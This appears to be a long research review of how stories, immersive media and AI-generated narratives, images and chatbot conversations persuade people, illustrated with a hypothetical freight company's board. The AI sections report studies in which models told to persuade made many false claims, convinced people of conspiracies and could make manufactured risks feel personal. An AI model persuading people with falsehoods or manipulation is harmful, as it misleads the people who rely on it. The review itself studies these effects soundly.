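In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) draw on psychologist Richard Gerrig's comparison of a reader to a traveller who leaves home, loses touch with some of it and comes back slightly changed. They treat this "transportation" as a state in which attention, imagery and feeling centre on the story's events.

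Researchers measure absorption with a questionnaire. After the story, readers rate 15 statements on a seven-point scale, so totals run from 15 to 105. Typical statements are "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it" and "The narrative affected me emotionally". Agreeing with some others, such as "I found my mind wandering while reading the narrative", lowers the total. Four of the statements are about how vividly the reader pictured particular characters or places.

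To check that the questionnaire could distinguish between stories, Green and Brock gave some students a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Other students read a version in which a clown blowing bubbles makes her giggle. The stabbing story averaged 74 for absorption and the clown story 62. The difference is in the expected direction, but the clown story's score suggests that absorption is a matter of degree and that most readers of most stories report a fair amount of it.

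Green and Brock proposed several ways in which absorption could change minds. Vivid imagery may make a story seem more like the reader's own experience, which is close to what Jain and Candy say about staged futures. Strong feelings about a character may give weight to what that character believes or suffers. Absorbed readers may also be unwilling or unable to argue with what they read, which psychologists call reduced counterarguing. Only the last of these involves weaker scrutiny, so the dockworker's letter could persuade a director through imagery and sympathy even while she kept objecting to it.

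### An experiment that reduced absorption

Most studies compare readers who became absorbed on their own with readers who didn't, so they can't show that absorption caused anything. Green and Brock's fourth experiment tried to change absorption directly. About 165 students read a three-page story about a starving boy and his dog, stranded on the ice. Each is tempted to kill the other for food, but neither does, and a pilot rescues them. Some students read the story normally, while others had to look for words too difficult for a nine- or ten-year-old. Another 135 read an unrelated story or none. All of them then rated how much they agreed with statements about loyalty and friendship, on a scale from 1 to 7.

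Readers who searched the story for difficult words averaged 59 for absorption, and those who read it normally averaged 64. Agreement with the story's values averaged 4.50 among students who hadn't read it, 4.65 among those who searched for difficult words and 4.86 among the normal readers. Searching for difficult words therefore removed more than half of the story's effect on agreement.

This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, but absorption fell by only five points, which is a small drop for such a large change in beliefs. The word hunt probably changed other things too. The hunters remembered slightly less of the story, and when they listed their thoughts, they mentioned 1.1 parts of it on average, against 1.9 for normal readers. When Green and Brock adjusted for the memory test, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically reliable, although it held up when they adjusted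 for the listed thoughts instead. So some of the effect may have come from the hunters taking in less of the story.

The same technique had failed with the story about the mall stabbing. Students told to look for difficult words were not reliably less absorbed, and several said they had tried but got caught up in the story. A director who resolves to stay detached from a good enough bulletin may have the same trouble.

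Loyalty is also a very different subject from the odds of a strike. The mall experiments are closer to a board's problem because they included questions about how often people are stabbed to death in the United States and in Ohio's malls. In the first experiment, the more absorbed half of the readers scored about a tenth higher on these questions than the less absorbed half, and the difference was reliable when Green and Brock combined three experiments. Nobody had assigned those readers to be absorbed, so people who already feared violence might have found the story more gripping. In a check on 50 students, though, beliefs measured some weeks earlier didn't predict how absorbed they became.

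### How much more persuasive are stories?

Researchers have since averaged the results of many such studies in meta-analyses. *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (Van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014) combined 132 results from 76 articles. Absorption correlated with feelings that matched the story at 0.57, with attitudes at 0.44, with intentions at 0.31 and with beliefs at 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

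These are respectable numbers for psychology, but they mostly come from readers describing their absorption and their opinions in the same questionnaire, and someone in a good mood may rate everything highly. Van Laer and colleagues found a hint of this. The average correlation was 0.34 in studies that used Green and Brock's scale and 0.56 in studies that used other scales, and the researchers suspect that cheerfully worded opening questions inflated the higher figure. Where studies reported age, the readers were also young. A third of the original studies had an average age between 18 and 22, and over 40 per cent didn't report age.

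The more practical choice for a strategy team is between a story and a plain memo. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) pooled 14 experiments in which some people received a single story and others a non-narrative message that set out reasons and evidence. All 14 measured the effect immediately and again one day to six months later. The results below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ. The figure in brackets is the number of readers out of 100 who would favour a proposal after the story if 50 would favour it after the plain message.

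| Outcome | Straight after | After a delay |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes together | 0.14 (56) | 0.16 (56) |
| Beliefs | 0.02 (51) | 0.11 (54) |
| Attitudes | 0.17 (57) | 0.19 (58) |
| Intentions | 0.16 (56) | 0.13 (55) |
| Behaviour | not measured | 0.15 (56) |

The story persuades about six more people in every 100 than a plain message does, with a margin of error from two to nine. On an evenly divided board of 12, that is less than one extra vote on average, although one vote can decide the outcome. The gap had hardly changed after an average of two months. This gives some support to practitioners who say that experiences of the future stay with people, but it also means that the effect of plain messages lasted about as well.

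Neither result for beliefs differs reliably from zero. This is some evidence against the sceptics' worry that a gripping film will make a director think a strike is more likely. If these studies are a guide, a story changes people's beliefs no more than a memo does. But 12 of the 14 studies dealt with health, and the margins of error are wide enough to include a moderate effect on beliefs, especially after a delay.

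*Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024), a review of the field, describes a meta-analysis by Zebregs and colleagues that fits this pattern. It found that statistics changed beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories had more effect on intentions. The two meta-analyses have conflicting results on attitudes. But if stories work mainly on intentions, a director could finish the bulletin still thinking a strike unlikely and vote as if she expected one. Asking directors how likely they think a strike is before and after the bulletin wouldn't detect that.

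Such studies can show different things depending on what they compare a story with. Oschatz and Marker point out that Braddock and Dillard's 2016 meta-analysis, another standard reference, used studies that compared a story with no message or an unrelated one, or compared people's views before and after the story. These studies can establish that stories change minds, but not that they change them more than a memo would.

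Absorption also explains little of stories' persuasive advantage. Oschatz and Marker estimated an effect of about 0.01 through absorption immediately after the message, compared with 0.13 through other routes. After a delay, they found no reliable contribution from absorption. Only about half of their studies had measured absorption, so the estimate is rough. Green and Appel cite a meta-analysis by Mar and colleagues in which people understood and remembered stories better than explanatory texts, which may help explain why stories persuade. If that is the main reason, much of what critics fear in stories also makes them useful for teaching.

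It is unclear whether the bulletin would be more persuasive than the letter. Shen, Sheer and Li (2015), in *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, pooled 25 studies with 9,330 people and found a small overall effect, much like Oschatz and Marker's. Stories in audio and video had a reliable effect, but printed ones did not. In Oschatz and Marker's smaller set of studies, printed stories had a slightly larger effect than audio and video at first and about the same effect later, but neither difference was reliable.

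### Watching alone and watching together

How closely absorption goes with persuasion may depend on the audience as well as the story. In *Storytelling in the digital era*, Van Laer, Feiereisen and Visconti (2019) analysed 138 results from 64 articles. The correlation between absorption and persuasion was 0.45 for commercial stories and 0.29 for non-commercial ones. It was 0.37 when people received the story alone and 0.27 when they received it with others. It was also higher for stories by amateurs (0.40) than for stories by professionals (0.29).

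The researchers suggest that people in company hold back their emotions for fear of what others will think. If so, a chair in version D who watches her bulletin alone the evening before might be easier to move than one who watches it with the board. But Green and Appel describe experiments by Tal-Or and colleagues in which viewers became more absorbed in a film when the person beside them, who was secretly working for the experimenters, showed enthusiasm for it. A strategy director who visibly loves the bulletin could have the same effect on the others watching.

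These comparisons are all between different studies, which also differed in other ways. Green and Appel suggest that commercial stories may be effective because opinions about consumer products are easier to change than firmly held ones. A board's view of a €400 million investment is probably closer to the firmly held kind, so the 0.45 figure shouldn't worry the freight company much.

### Headsets and the sense of being there

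Immersive equipment is supposed to make a story more powerful by creating presence, the sense of being physically inside the place it depicts. Presence is different from absorption. A viewer in a headset can feel that she is standing on a quay and still be bored, and a reader can be engrossed in the dockworker's letter without feeling that she has left her chair.

*Present, empathetic, and persuaded* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2024) pooled 25 studies comparing stories presented in more and less immersive media. The more immersive versions greatly increased presence but increased empathy and persuasion only a little. They had no reliable effect on transportation, though only four studies tested this.

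So viewers felt much more strongly that they were there, but were only slightly more persuaded. If presence strongly affected persuasion, such a large increase should have produced a larger gain. Presence may still help, with the novelty of the equipment distracting viewers and cancelling out some of the benefit. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same headset and story and changing only how convincing the surroundings are. Until they do, a company that buys headsets for its directors can expect them to feel present in the scene, but can't count on the headsets to change their votes. Headsets also isolate directors from one another, and absorption and persuasion seem to be most closely linked when people watch alone.

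All of this is weak evidence about rooms like those of Hawaii 2050, where visitors swore an oath and actors responded to them, because taking part in a scene may well affect people differently from watching one.

### Do absorbed people object less?

People resist stories less than other messages, according to a 2020 meta-analysis by Ratcliff and Sun that Green and Appel describe. Resistance included arguing back, anger, disparaging the message and feeling that it threatened one's freedom to choose. The difference held even when the story's intent to persuade was obvious. A board that knows the team wants the ports built may therefore still challenge a film less than a slide deck.

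That finding concerns stories rather than absorption, for which the evidence is mostly correlational. Van Laer and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis found a correlation of −0.20 between absorption and critical thoughts. Suppose 100 readers are split into a more absorbed half and a less absorbed half. If absorption were unrelated to criticism, about 25 of the 50 more absorbed readers would be among the 50 who criticised the story least. With a correlation of −0.20, about 28 would be.

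Green and Brock had found a much larger gap in their second experiment. They asked 69 students to reread the mall story and circle anything that rang false, a task they named after Pinocchio. The less absorbed half circled 10.5 passages on average and the more absorbed half 4.1. How much students generally enjoyed thinking made no difference. But the experiment can't show that absorption caused the gap, because readers who keep noticing false notes will find it hard to get absorbed. Instructions meant to change absorption didn't settle the question, because they had no reliable effect in that experiment.

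People also become less absorbed in a narrative advertisement when they find it corny or oversentimental, according to Green and Appel. A letter that dwells too heavily on the dockworker's misery might lose the directors' attention altogether. This reaction offers some protection, but only against the clumsiest attempts at manipulation.

Later research has also complicated the idea that people absorbed in a story lose touch with the real world. Green and Appel describe a study by Tchernev and colleagues in which people who were more absorbed also thought more about themselves and the real world. In other research, absorbed viewers argued with a character who was behaving badly, without rejecting the story as a whole. A director could be engrossed in the bulletin and spend most of it disagreeing with the union leader on screen, but she might not question why the team had written the union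 leader that way.

A board may be more critical of a story than students would be. Van Laer and colleagues suggest that people evaluate a story more carefully when it has consequences for them personally, which could explain why absorption was only weakly related to critical thoughts. This is a guess they didn't test.

### Do absorbed people reason worse?

Absorption in a story worsens people's reasoning if it makes them less able to tell a good case from a bad one. Raising fewer objections doesn't by itself show this. The mall story was adapted from a true account, so a student who circled ten false notes in it had not necessarily judged it better than one who circled four, and may have been wrong more often.

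Krause and Rucker came closest to testing this, in a 2020 study that Green and Appel summarise. People paid less attention to the quality of arguments when these were part of a story. Weak arguments were more persuasive within a story, while strong arguments were more persuasive as plain facts. This is evidence of poorer judgement, and it ought to worry practitioners. It also gives a team with a strong case for automated ports a reason to leave out the dockworker's story, so a board that receives a film might reasonably wonder why the team didn't trust the figures. However, the study compared stories with facts and didn't vary how absorbing the stories were.

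Strange and Leung (1999) told participants that a story about a student dropping out of high school was not typical, but the story still influenced their beliefs about why students drop out. Directors who have just heard that their crane operator is untypical may generalise from him anyway.

Other results suggest that absorption isn't what weakens scrutiny. Fazio and colleagues planted false facts in stories and in lists, and people later gave more wrong answers after reading the lists than after reading the stories. How absorbed they were in the stories made no difference. Dahlstrom found that readers were more likely to accept a claim if it caused something to happen later in the plot, and that this effect lasted at least two weeks, again regardless of absorption. So if the bulletin's plot depends on automation causing a strike, the directors should check that claim first, even if the film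 doesn't absorb them.

Absorption may even help in some cases. Jonathan Cohen and colleagues gave readers a story in which two characters disagreed about campus demonstrations over the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The more absorbed readers ended up with more moderate views, but those who identified with the character on their own side became more extreme. A port story with an equally sympathetic dockworker and engineer might make some directors more open to the other side, but a director who had once worked on the docks might become more certain of her opinion.

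The most recent large meta-analysis doesn't resolve the question either. *Verbal Persuasion in Marketing* (Orazi, Hamby and colleagues, 2025) compared "narrative processing", which includes absorption, with "analytical processing", which includes weighing arguments and objecting to them. Its appendix covers 229 results from 129 studies. Narrative processing was more closely linked to how people responded, by about 0.28 on the correlation scale after adjustment for other differences between the studies. This advantage was smaller for practical products, which would include a container port, than for products people buy for pleasure.

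Analytical processing, as the researchers define it, includes arguments both for and against a message. People who think carefully should accept good messages and reject bad ones, so even excellent thinking could have little average effect on persuasion across many messages. A small average effect would therefore not show that stories persuade because people don't think about them.

A proper test would vary how absorbing the story is separately from the quality of its case. The freight company could have a language model write up one set of claims about the ports as a gripping story and as a dull one of the same length. Both versions would contain ten planted errors, such as savings that don't add up or a strike rate taken from one unusual year, and ten surprising but correct claims. Participants would read one version, chosen at random, and mark everything they would challenge. Green and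 Brock's questionnaire would check whether the gripping version had absorbed people more, and a memory test would show whether both groups had followed the text.

Suppose readers of the dull version catch seven of the ten errors and wrongly challenge five of the ten correct claims. If readers of the gripping version catch five errors and wrongly challenge three correct claims, they are more lenient but about as good at telling errors from facts. If they catch five errors and wrongly challenge five correct claims, they can no longer tell the difference, and absorption has damaged their reasoning. Counting only objections, as most of the existing research does, can't distinguish leniency from bad judgement. Some participants should do the marking straight after reading and others a week later, because the directors in version B vote at once and those in version A have time to recover.

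## Does generation by AI make stories and images more persuasive?

People wrote almost all the stories in the research on absorption. If AI models write more persuasive ones, a board that isn't swayed by a consultant's film might still be swayed by the freight company's generated bulletin. If models only match human writers, the bulletin is no more persuasive than the film, but a team can make as many bulletins as it likes. Published experiments give little evidence that AI-generated stories and images are more persuasive than those made by people, though most of the experiments used models that are now several generations old.

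### Stories written by models

In *Can AI tell good stories?*, Chu and Liu (2024) compared stories that social scientists had used in research and campaigns with versions by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4. In three experiments with preregistered hypotheses and analyses, ChatGPT's stories often persuaded readers about as well as the human ones did. Readers were less absorbed in the AI versions in one experiment and about equally absorbed in the other two. In the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, Chu says that AI is "still weaker at writing engaging stories than people are", but one result out of three isn't enough to support that claim.

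Readers generally raised fewer objections to ChatGPT's stories than to human-written ones, even though they were no more absorbed in them. Chu and Liu point to the model's fluent and logical prose, and a coherent story may give readers fewer inconsistencies to object to. That is a problem for a board, because an incoherent plot used to be a useful sign that nobody had thought the future through. Readers were less absorbed and more critical when a story was labelled as AI-generated, so the effect probably depends on their not knowing that AI wrote it.

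A handful of stories can differ for reasons unrelated to who wrote them. Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *I, ChatGPT* by using 200 stories. They wrote 100 prompts, each asking for an entertaining story of up to 400 words on a different subject, such as a creative saleswoman. Students at a German university had 50 minutes to write one story each, and ChatGPT, using the even older GPT-3.5, answered the same prompts. Then 380 people read one story each, with no mention of AI until the end.

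The students' stories averaged 4.90 out of 7 for absorption and ChatGPT's averaged 4.65, a gap of 0.21 standard deviations. A randomly chosen reader of a student's story would be more absorbed than a randomly chosen reader of a ChatGPT story about 56% of the time. Readers enjoyed both kinds of story equally and found them equally original and thought-provoking.

Pronouns may explain the gap. "I", "me" and "my" made up 2.8 per cent of the students' words and only 0.2 per cent of ChatGPT's, and most of the difference in absorption disappeared once the researchers controlled for personal pronouns. They didn't vary the pronouns directly, so something else about the students' style could be responsible. But if pronouns are the cause, a team could close most of the gap by telling the model to write in the first person, as the dockworker's letter already does.

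Readers also struggled to tell whether AI had written a text. Appel and colleagues found no reliable difference in how strongly people suspected AI of writing the two kinds of story. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), between 33 and 48 per cent of readers suspected AI when it had written the story, but so did 28 per cent of those who read a control text not written by AI.

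GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, and the students weren't professional writers. Appel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Raffloer and Green in which readers enjoyed romance and science fiction stories by AI more than those by graduate students. Today's models would probably do better still against students. It is harder to say how they would do against a good novelist or an experienced speechwriter, because these experiments didn't include that comparison.

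### Photorealistic streets

The closest test of a generated future used pictures. In *AI-generated visuals of car-free US cities help improve support for sustainable policies*, Dubey, Hardy and colleagues (2024) told Americans about a hypothetical bill to expand public transport, pavements, and bus and bike lanes. They worded it to be ambitious and antagonistic, because real proposals like this tend to become polarising. For each part of the bill, participants saw a well-known street as it looks today, such as the I-35 motorway in Austin. One group then read a short description of how the bill would change the street, another saw the change in a simple cartoon-like drawing, and the third saw it in a photorealistic image made with DALL-E 2. The researchers didn't tell participants that AI had made the images.

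The table shows average support on a scale from 1 to 10 among the 1,486 people in the first study's analysis.

| What participants saw | Support, everyone | Support, Republicans | Republicans willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5.4 | 3.7 | 17.6% |
| Simple drawings | 6.0 | 3.5 | 16.7% |
| Photorealistic AI images | 6.4 | 4.8 | 32.5% |

The standard deviation of support was about 3.1 points. Support was 1.0 ÷ 3.1, or 0.32, standard deviations higher with the AI images than with the text, but only 0.4 ÷ 3.1, or 0.13, higher than with the drawings, so more than half of the gain over text came from having any picture. If 50 people in 100 would favour the bill after reading the text, about 58 would after seeing the drawings and 63 after seeing the AI images.

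Republicans responded differently. The drawings did not raise their support, but the photorealistic images raised it by more than a point. This may be the study's best evidence that realism persuades, but it comes from only 257 people split into three groups. When Dubey and colleagues repeated the experiment with new images from another model, Stable Diffusion, they found the same overall result. Republicans showed a similar pattern, but not all of the differences were statistically reliable.

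In *Visualizing greener cities*, a commentary published with the study, Metze and Rojas-Padilla (2024) mistakenly write that Republicans also became more supportive after seeing the simple illustrations. Their average was 3.5, against 3.7 for text. The commentary also describes it as transparent who had created the images, which seems inconsistent with participants not knowing about the AI. Metze and Rojas-Padilla usefully ask whether the images worked because of their colours, composition, people, realism or story, but the experiment can't separate these effects.

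The second study also measured how well the material helped people imagine the bill's results. The AI images scored 8.4 out of 10, text 7.0 and the drawings 6.6. The AI images' lead over the drawings is about 0.8 standard deviations, roughly six times the first study's difference in support. As with headsets, a large gain in vividness brought only a small change in opinion. This is mildly reassuring for boards, because a director may picture an automated port very clearly and still vote much as she would have anyway.

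None of this tests the effect of AI generation itself. The comparison was between photorealistic and cruder images, and an architect's rendering of the same street might have worked just as well. Dubey and colleagues say they don't claim that AI-generated images are better than similar ones made by people. They present AI as a tool for producing realistic and personalised images easily and "at scale".

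### Facts, stories and false claims

Most recent research on AI persuasion concerns conversation. By far the largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 77,000 adults in Britain took part, and those in the main groups discussed a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

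In each conversation, the model followed one of eight instructions. The plainest, to be as persuasive as it could, moved people by 8.3 points on average. The table shows how much each of the other seven raised or lowered that effect, using figures from Hackenburg and colleagues' supplement. The last column gives the number of checkable factual claims per conversation in the third of their three studies, where the plain instruction produced 4.3.

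| Instruction to the model | Change in effect (points) | Factual claims |
|---|---|---|
| Give plenty of facts and evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Draw out the person's views first | −1.53 | 2.4 |

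Telling the model to use stories made no difference to its persuasiveness, to within about half a point. Telling it to use many facts made it 27 per cent more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the density of information is the key to AI persuasion. The table broadly supports this, but the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because models that cited other people's agreement made about as many claims as those that argued like politicians and were no more persuasive for it.

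These were anecdotes typed into a political argument, so they are weak evidence about films or staged rooms. They are still evidence against the assumption that storytelling is a model's most powerful way to persuade an audience. The freight company's directors may be more wary of the bulletin than of the background paper, with its dozens of statistics about ports. But if a model wrote the paper to win them over, the paper could well sway them more than the bulletin.

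The claims were also less accurate when the model made more of them. The researchers had another model check 466,769 claims against the web, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent were accurate when it was told to supply plenty of facts, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training, people's views moved by 15.9 points, and a typical conversation contained 22 claims, of which six or seven were false. The average across all conditions was under six claims, of which about one was false.

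Hackenburg and colleagues found little evidence that false claims made the messages more persuasive. When they told one model to make information up, it made more false claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. The errors seem to be a side effect of asking for many facts. Newer models aren't necessarily more accurate, since GPT-4.5 made more inaccurate claims than GPT-3.5, which was more than two years older. A team could ask for a lot of evidence in good faith and still give the board a paper full of mistakes, so the sources behind version A's three futures protect the directors only if somebody checks them.

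Models can also argue successfully for falsehoods. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on three preregistered studies of people in conversation with a model. So a director's sense that the model made a good case is weak evidence that the case is true.

Most of these experiments measured whether people changed their minds, not whether they decided well. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) did measure how well people decided. Participants made decisions with the help of an AI's predictions, and some also read narrative explanations by a language model. The explanations made people somewhat more likely to follow the predictions, but their decisions were about as accurate as with the predictions alone, however persuasive the text was. Early signs suggested that the more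 persuasive narratives could make decisions worse. A story that sounds like an explanation may therefore make directors more likely to accept a forecast without helping them spot a bad one.

### A future written around one person

Version D depends on tailoring, and one experiment came close to testing it. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people write about their own lives in a possible future. A participant fills in a form about her circumstances. One AI agent then writes an opening in which the future event reaches her, another predicts how it would affect her, and a third arranges this into a plot. She continues the story herself, and whenever she pauses, a fourth agent suggests the next few words, which she can accept or ignore.

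One experiment had 1,007 American participants and used an imagined future in which cuts to training grants meant a 14-month wait for a specialist. The other had 894 participants and used one in which a cyberattack on satellites disrupted everyday life. Some participants read an expert-written story on the same subject instead. Others used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

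Both times, the personalised future felt closer to people's own lives than the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Its effect on policy support varied much more, with increases over the expert's story of 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellite security. If 50 in 100 people would back each policy after the expert's story, these increases are equivalent to 56 and 71 backing it after the personalised future. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had firmer opinions on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security.

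The satellite result is the strongest in favour of AI in any of these experiments, but the expert stories were not very persuasive. Compared with writing about something irrelevant, the personalised future raised support by 0.67 standard deviations for satellites and by 0.10 for science funding, which isn't statistically reliable. Subtracting the personalised future's advantage over the expert stories from these figures shows that the expert's story raised support by only about 0.13 for satellites and not at all for science funding. The science story was also about a girl whose cancer was cured, whereas participants using the system wrote about their own delayed treatment. A grimmer story by a good writer might have closed some of the gap.

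It is also unclear how much the AI contributed. Participants accepted about one in six of its suggestions, and those who accepted more were no more affected. The model mostly supplied settings and physical details, and participants wrote the worry and panic themselves. No participants wrote about the same future without AI, so the effect may come largely from imagining that future in one's own life, which a facilitator could prompt with a worksheet. In that case, the model would mainly be useful for giving each person a plausible starting point. The study used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model well behind current ones, so a newer model might add more.

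Personal detail also caused problems. Two participants complained of untrue details, including a phone call to an aunt who had died. Others found the satellite attack too apocalyptic to believe. About one in eight critical comments on the science experiment came from people so caught up in their own predicament that they thought less about funding policy. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that someone could use such a system to make a "manufactured" risk feel personal, because whoever runs it chooses the scenario and decides how hard the agents steer.

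Tailoring helps much less in political conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the person's starting opinion and reasons, and in some cases age, politics and other details. This added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method of personalising added as much as one point. According to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on this research, Lin and colleagues found no gain from personalisation. Their chatbots were still persuasive. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that talking for about six minutes with a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

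These small figures may understate what a strategy team could do. Even without a profile, a chatbot can use people's answers to tailor its replies, so the comparison was between some tailoring and slightly more. A film can't adjust to its viewer, so information gathered beforehand may make more difference. A team that has interviewed the chair and read years of board minutes also knows far more about her than her age and party. These differences are a reason to run the experiment with films. Until somebody does, fears about a bulletin tailored to a director's exact weakness are mostly speculation.

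### What a cheaper message is worth

Generated video is the largest gap in the evidence. There seems to be no published experiment that compares a generated film with a conventional one on the same subject, even though companies such as Unum already show generated films to their executives. The nearest benchmark is for professionally made video adverts on policy issues, which had an average effect of about 4.5 points in the recent studies of chatbots, as reported by Brewminate. Hackenburg and colleagues found an effect of 6.1 points from a 200-word text by GPT-4o. The audiences and issues differed, so this doesn't show that text is more persuasive than video, but a team has little reason to assume that a film would be its strongest material.

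Talking to the dockworker would probably sway directors more than reading his letter, at least on the day. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than the 200-word text. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this contrasts with smaller experiments by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025). But a month later the advantage had almost disappeared, as the conversation's effect had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2 and the text's from 6.1 to 3.0. Directors who vote straight after talking to an AI character would do so when its influence is strongest, and delaying the vote would remove much of that influence.

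A team can also generate many versions and keep the best, as the freight company might do by testing 40 letters on its staff. In a similar approach, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change people's minds most, then had it choose each reply from at least 12 candidates. For openly available models, this added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3 and made their claims slightly less accurate. For commercial models, it added only 0.6 points to an effect of 9.8, possibly because their candidate replies were too alike.

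Making more versions brings diminishing returns. If the letters' effects follow a bell curve, the best of 12 will on average be 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 40 only 2.2. The team also has to identify the best letter. Even with almost 500 people in each group, Dubey and colleagues could only just detect the difference between photographic images and drawings. A panel of 50 employees would often pick the wrong letter, and the team can't run trials on the dozen directors it really wants to persuade. A national campaign, with millions of viewers to test on, would benefit much more from cheap variants than a strategy team would.

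AI's clear advantage is in production. It can quickly and cheaply write stories that roughly match those of amateurs and ordinary researchers, make realistic pictures of places that don't exist, and describe a separate future for each of a thousand people. There is limited evidence that the results are more persuasive than good human work on the same subject, and the best of it comes from a single experiment on satellites. AI also makes targeting cheaper, but targeting has added little to persuasion wherever researchers have isolated its effect.

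The low cost of AI generation can change what reaches a board even if each film is no more persuasive than before. A strategy team that wanted to make a film used to need a budget, and usually had to persuade a manager to approve it. If the team generates the film with AI, the directors may be the first people outside the team to question whether it should have been made.

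## Are executives and officials as easily moved as other people?

The directors who watch a generated bulletin may be the first people to judge it critically, so it matters whether people in authority are harder to sway. Most participants in the experiments on stories and AI were students or members of the public who had nothing at stake, often knew little about the subject and had nobody to consult. A director has money and a reputation at stake, years of experience, and staff who can check a claim, as officials could when Clinton asked them about *The Cobra Event*.

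Researchers have run only a handful of experiments on people with authority. In these, politicians and officials misread evidence in much the same ways as everyone else, although stories didn't impress them much. None of the experiments used a film or a staged scene, and none tested a company's board.

### Story briefs and data briefs

The closest tests come from public health, where researchers want legislators to read their findings. In *Communicating prevention messages to policy makers*, Stamatakis, McBride and Brownson (2010) suggested that stories could help. Brownson has since worked on two trials of the idea, and neither gives it much support.

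*The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers* (Petkovic, Welch and colleagues, 2016) describes the first trial, in which Brownson's team emailed American state legislators, their staff and senior administrators one of four briefs on breast cancer screening. Each brief was built around either a story or data, and used either state or local figures. Among the 291 people who responded, staff found the story with state figures most useful, while legislators preferred the data with state figures. A later review, *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, reports the same split in which briefs people wanted to use and share. A story might therefore help a brief get past the staff who decide what legislators read, even though the legislators themselves preferred data.

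Dodson, Parks and colleagues (2024), in *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, ran the second trial with 331 elected local officials. Each read one of four briefs on how zoning rules could reduce obesity. The usual brief gave the facts in plain language. The story brief compared the daily life of someone in an area zoned only for family houses with that of someone in a similar situation in a mixed-use neighbourhood. A third brief presented the risks in easy-to-grasp figures and graphics, and a fourth combined these with the story. The table shows how many officials agreed with each statement.

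| Brief | It affected me emotionally | It gave a strong reason to act | I am likely to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 25.6% | 58.5% | 42.7% |
| Risk figures | 28.4% | 51.9% | 46.9% |
| Story | 38.8% | 31.7% | 36.6% |
| Story and risk figures | 36.1% | 42.2% | 40.2% |

Only the differences in the middle column are statistically reliable. Stories affected officials emotionally more than the other briefs did, which is why Dodson and colleagues recommend them for raising awareness, but with about 80 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the story did poorly as a reason to act is much stronger. Officials rated the briefs in seven ways, and a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance even in seven attempts.

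Officials seem to recognise that one family's experience is a weak reason to rezone a town, which sceptics could take as good news. But the trial recorded only what officials said about the briefs, not what they did afterwards. Officials who know they ought to prefer data will probably say they do, and a story can influence a vote without the voter ever calling it a reason. The story brief also probably had less room for facts. Only about 4 per cent of the 7,950 invited officials finished the survey, so people who like research may be overrepresented.

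*Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* describes another trial, which measured behaviour instead, using emails to state legislators about child maltreatment. Some emails gave figures for the legislator's own state and the cost to its public services, some gave only the state figures, and some gave only national figures. According to Dodson and colleagues, local economic evidence made legislators more likely to engage with the material, but only if they were Democrats. Whether the evidence interested a politician could depend on what they already thought.

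### Politicians misread plain tables too

If stories are a poor basis for decisions, decision makers could be given tables of figures instead. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) tested how well 954 Danish city councillors could read one. The councillors first said whether they thought public or private providers should run public services, a long-running argument in Danish politics. They then saw invented figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools. The first school had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied, and the second had 47 satisfied and 9 dissatisfied. The first has more satisfied parents, but the second does better, with 84 per cent satisfied against 77.

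When the researchers called the schools A and B, about three-quarters of the councillors picked the right one, whatever their politics, but their politics mattered a great deal when the labels were "public" and "private". In this experiment and a similar one on road maintenance, between 84 and 98 per cent of councillors got the answer right if it fitted their views, compared with between 38 and 61 per cent of those whose views it contradicted most. The pattern was statistically reliable in three of the four comparisons.

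A sample of 1,006 Danish citizens showed a similar bias about schools but not about roads, and the differences between citizens and politicians were not reliable. *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, however, reports that politicians resist attempts to correct this kind of bias more than the general public does.

More evidence didn't remove the bias. In a third experiment, councillors compared a public and a private provider of rehabilitation after surgery, using one, three or five rows of figures that all favoured the same provider. Baekgaard and colleagues expected extra rows to overcome the councillors' prior views, but those views mattered more with five rows than with one, at least when the private provider did better. Two of the researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, described the results for a general audience in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*,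 under the headline claim that politicians given more evidence "double down".

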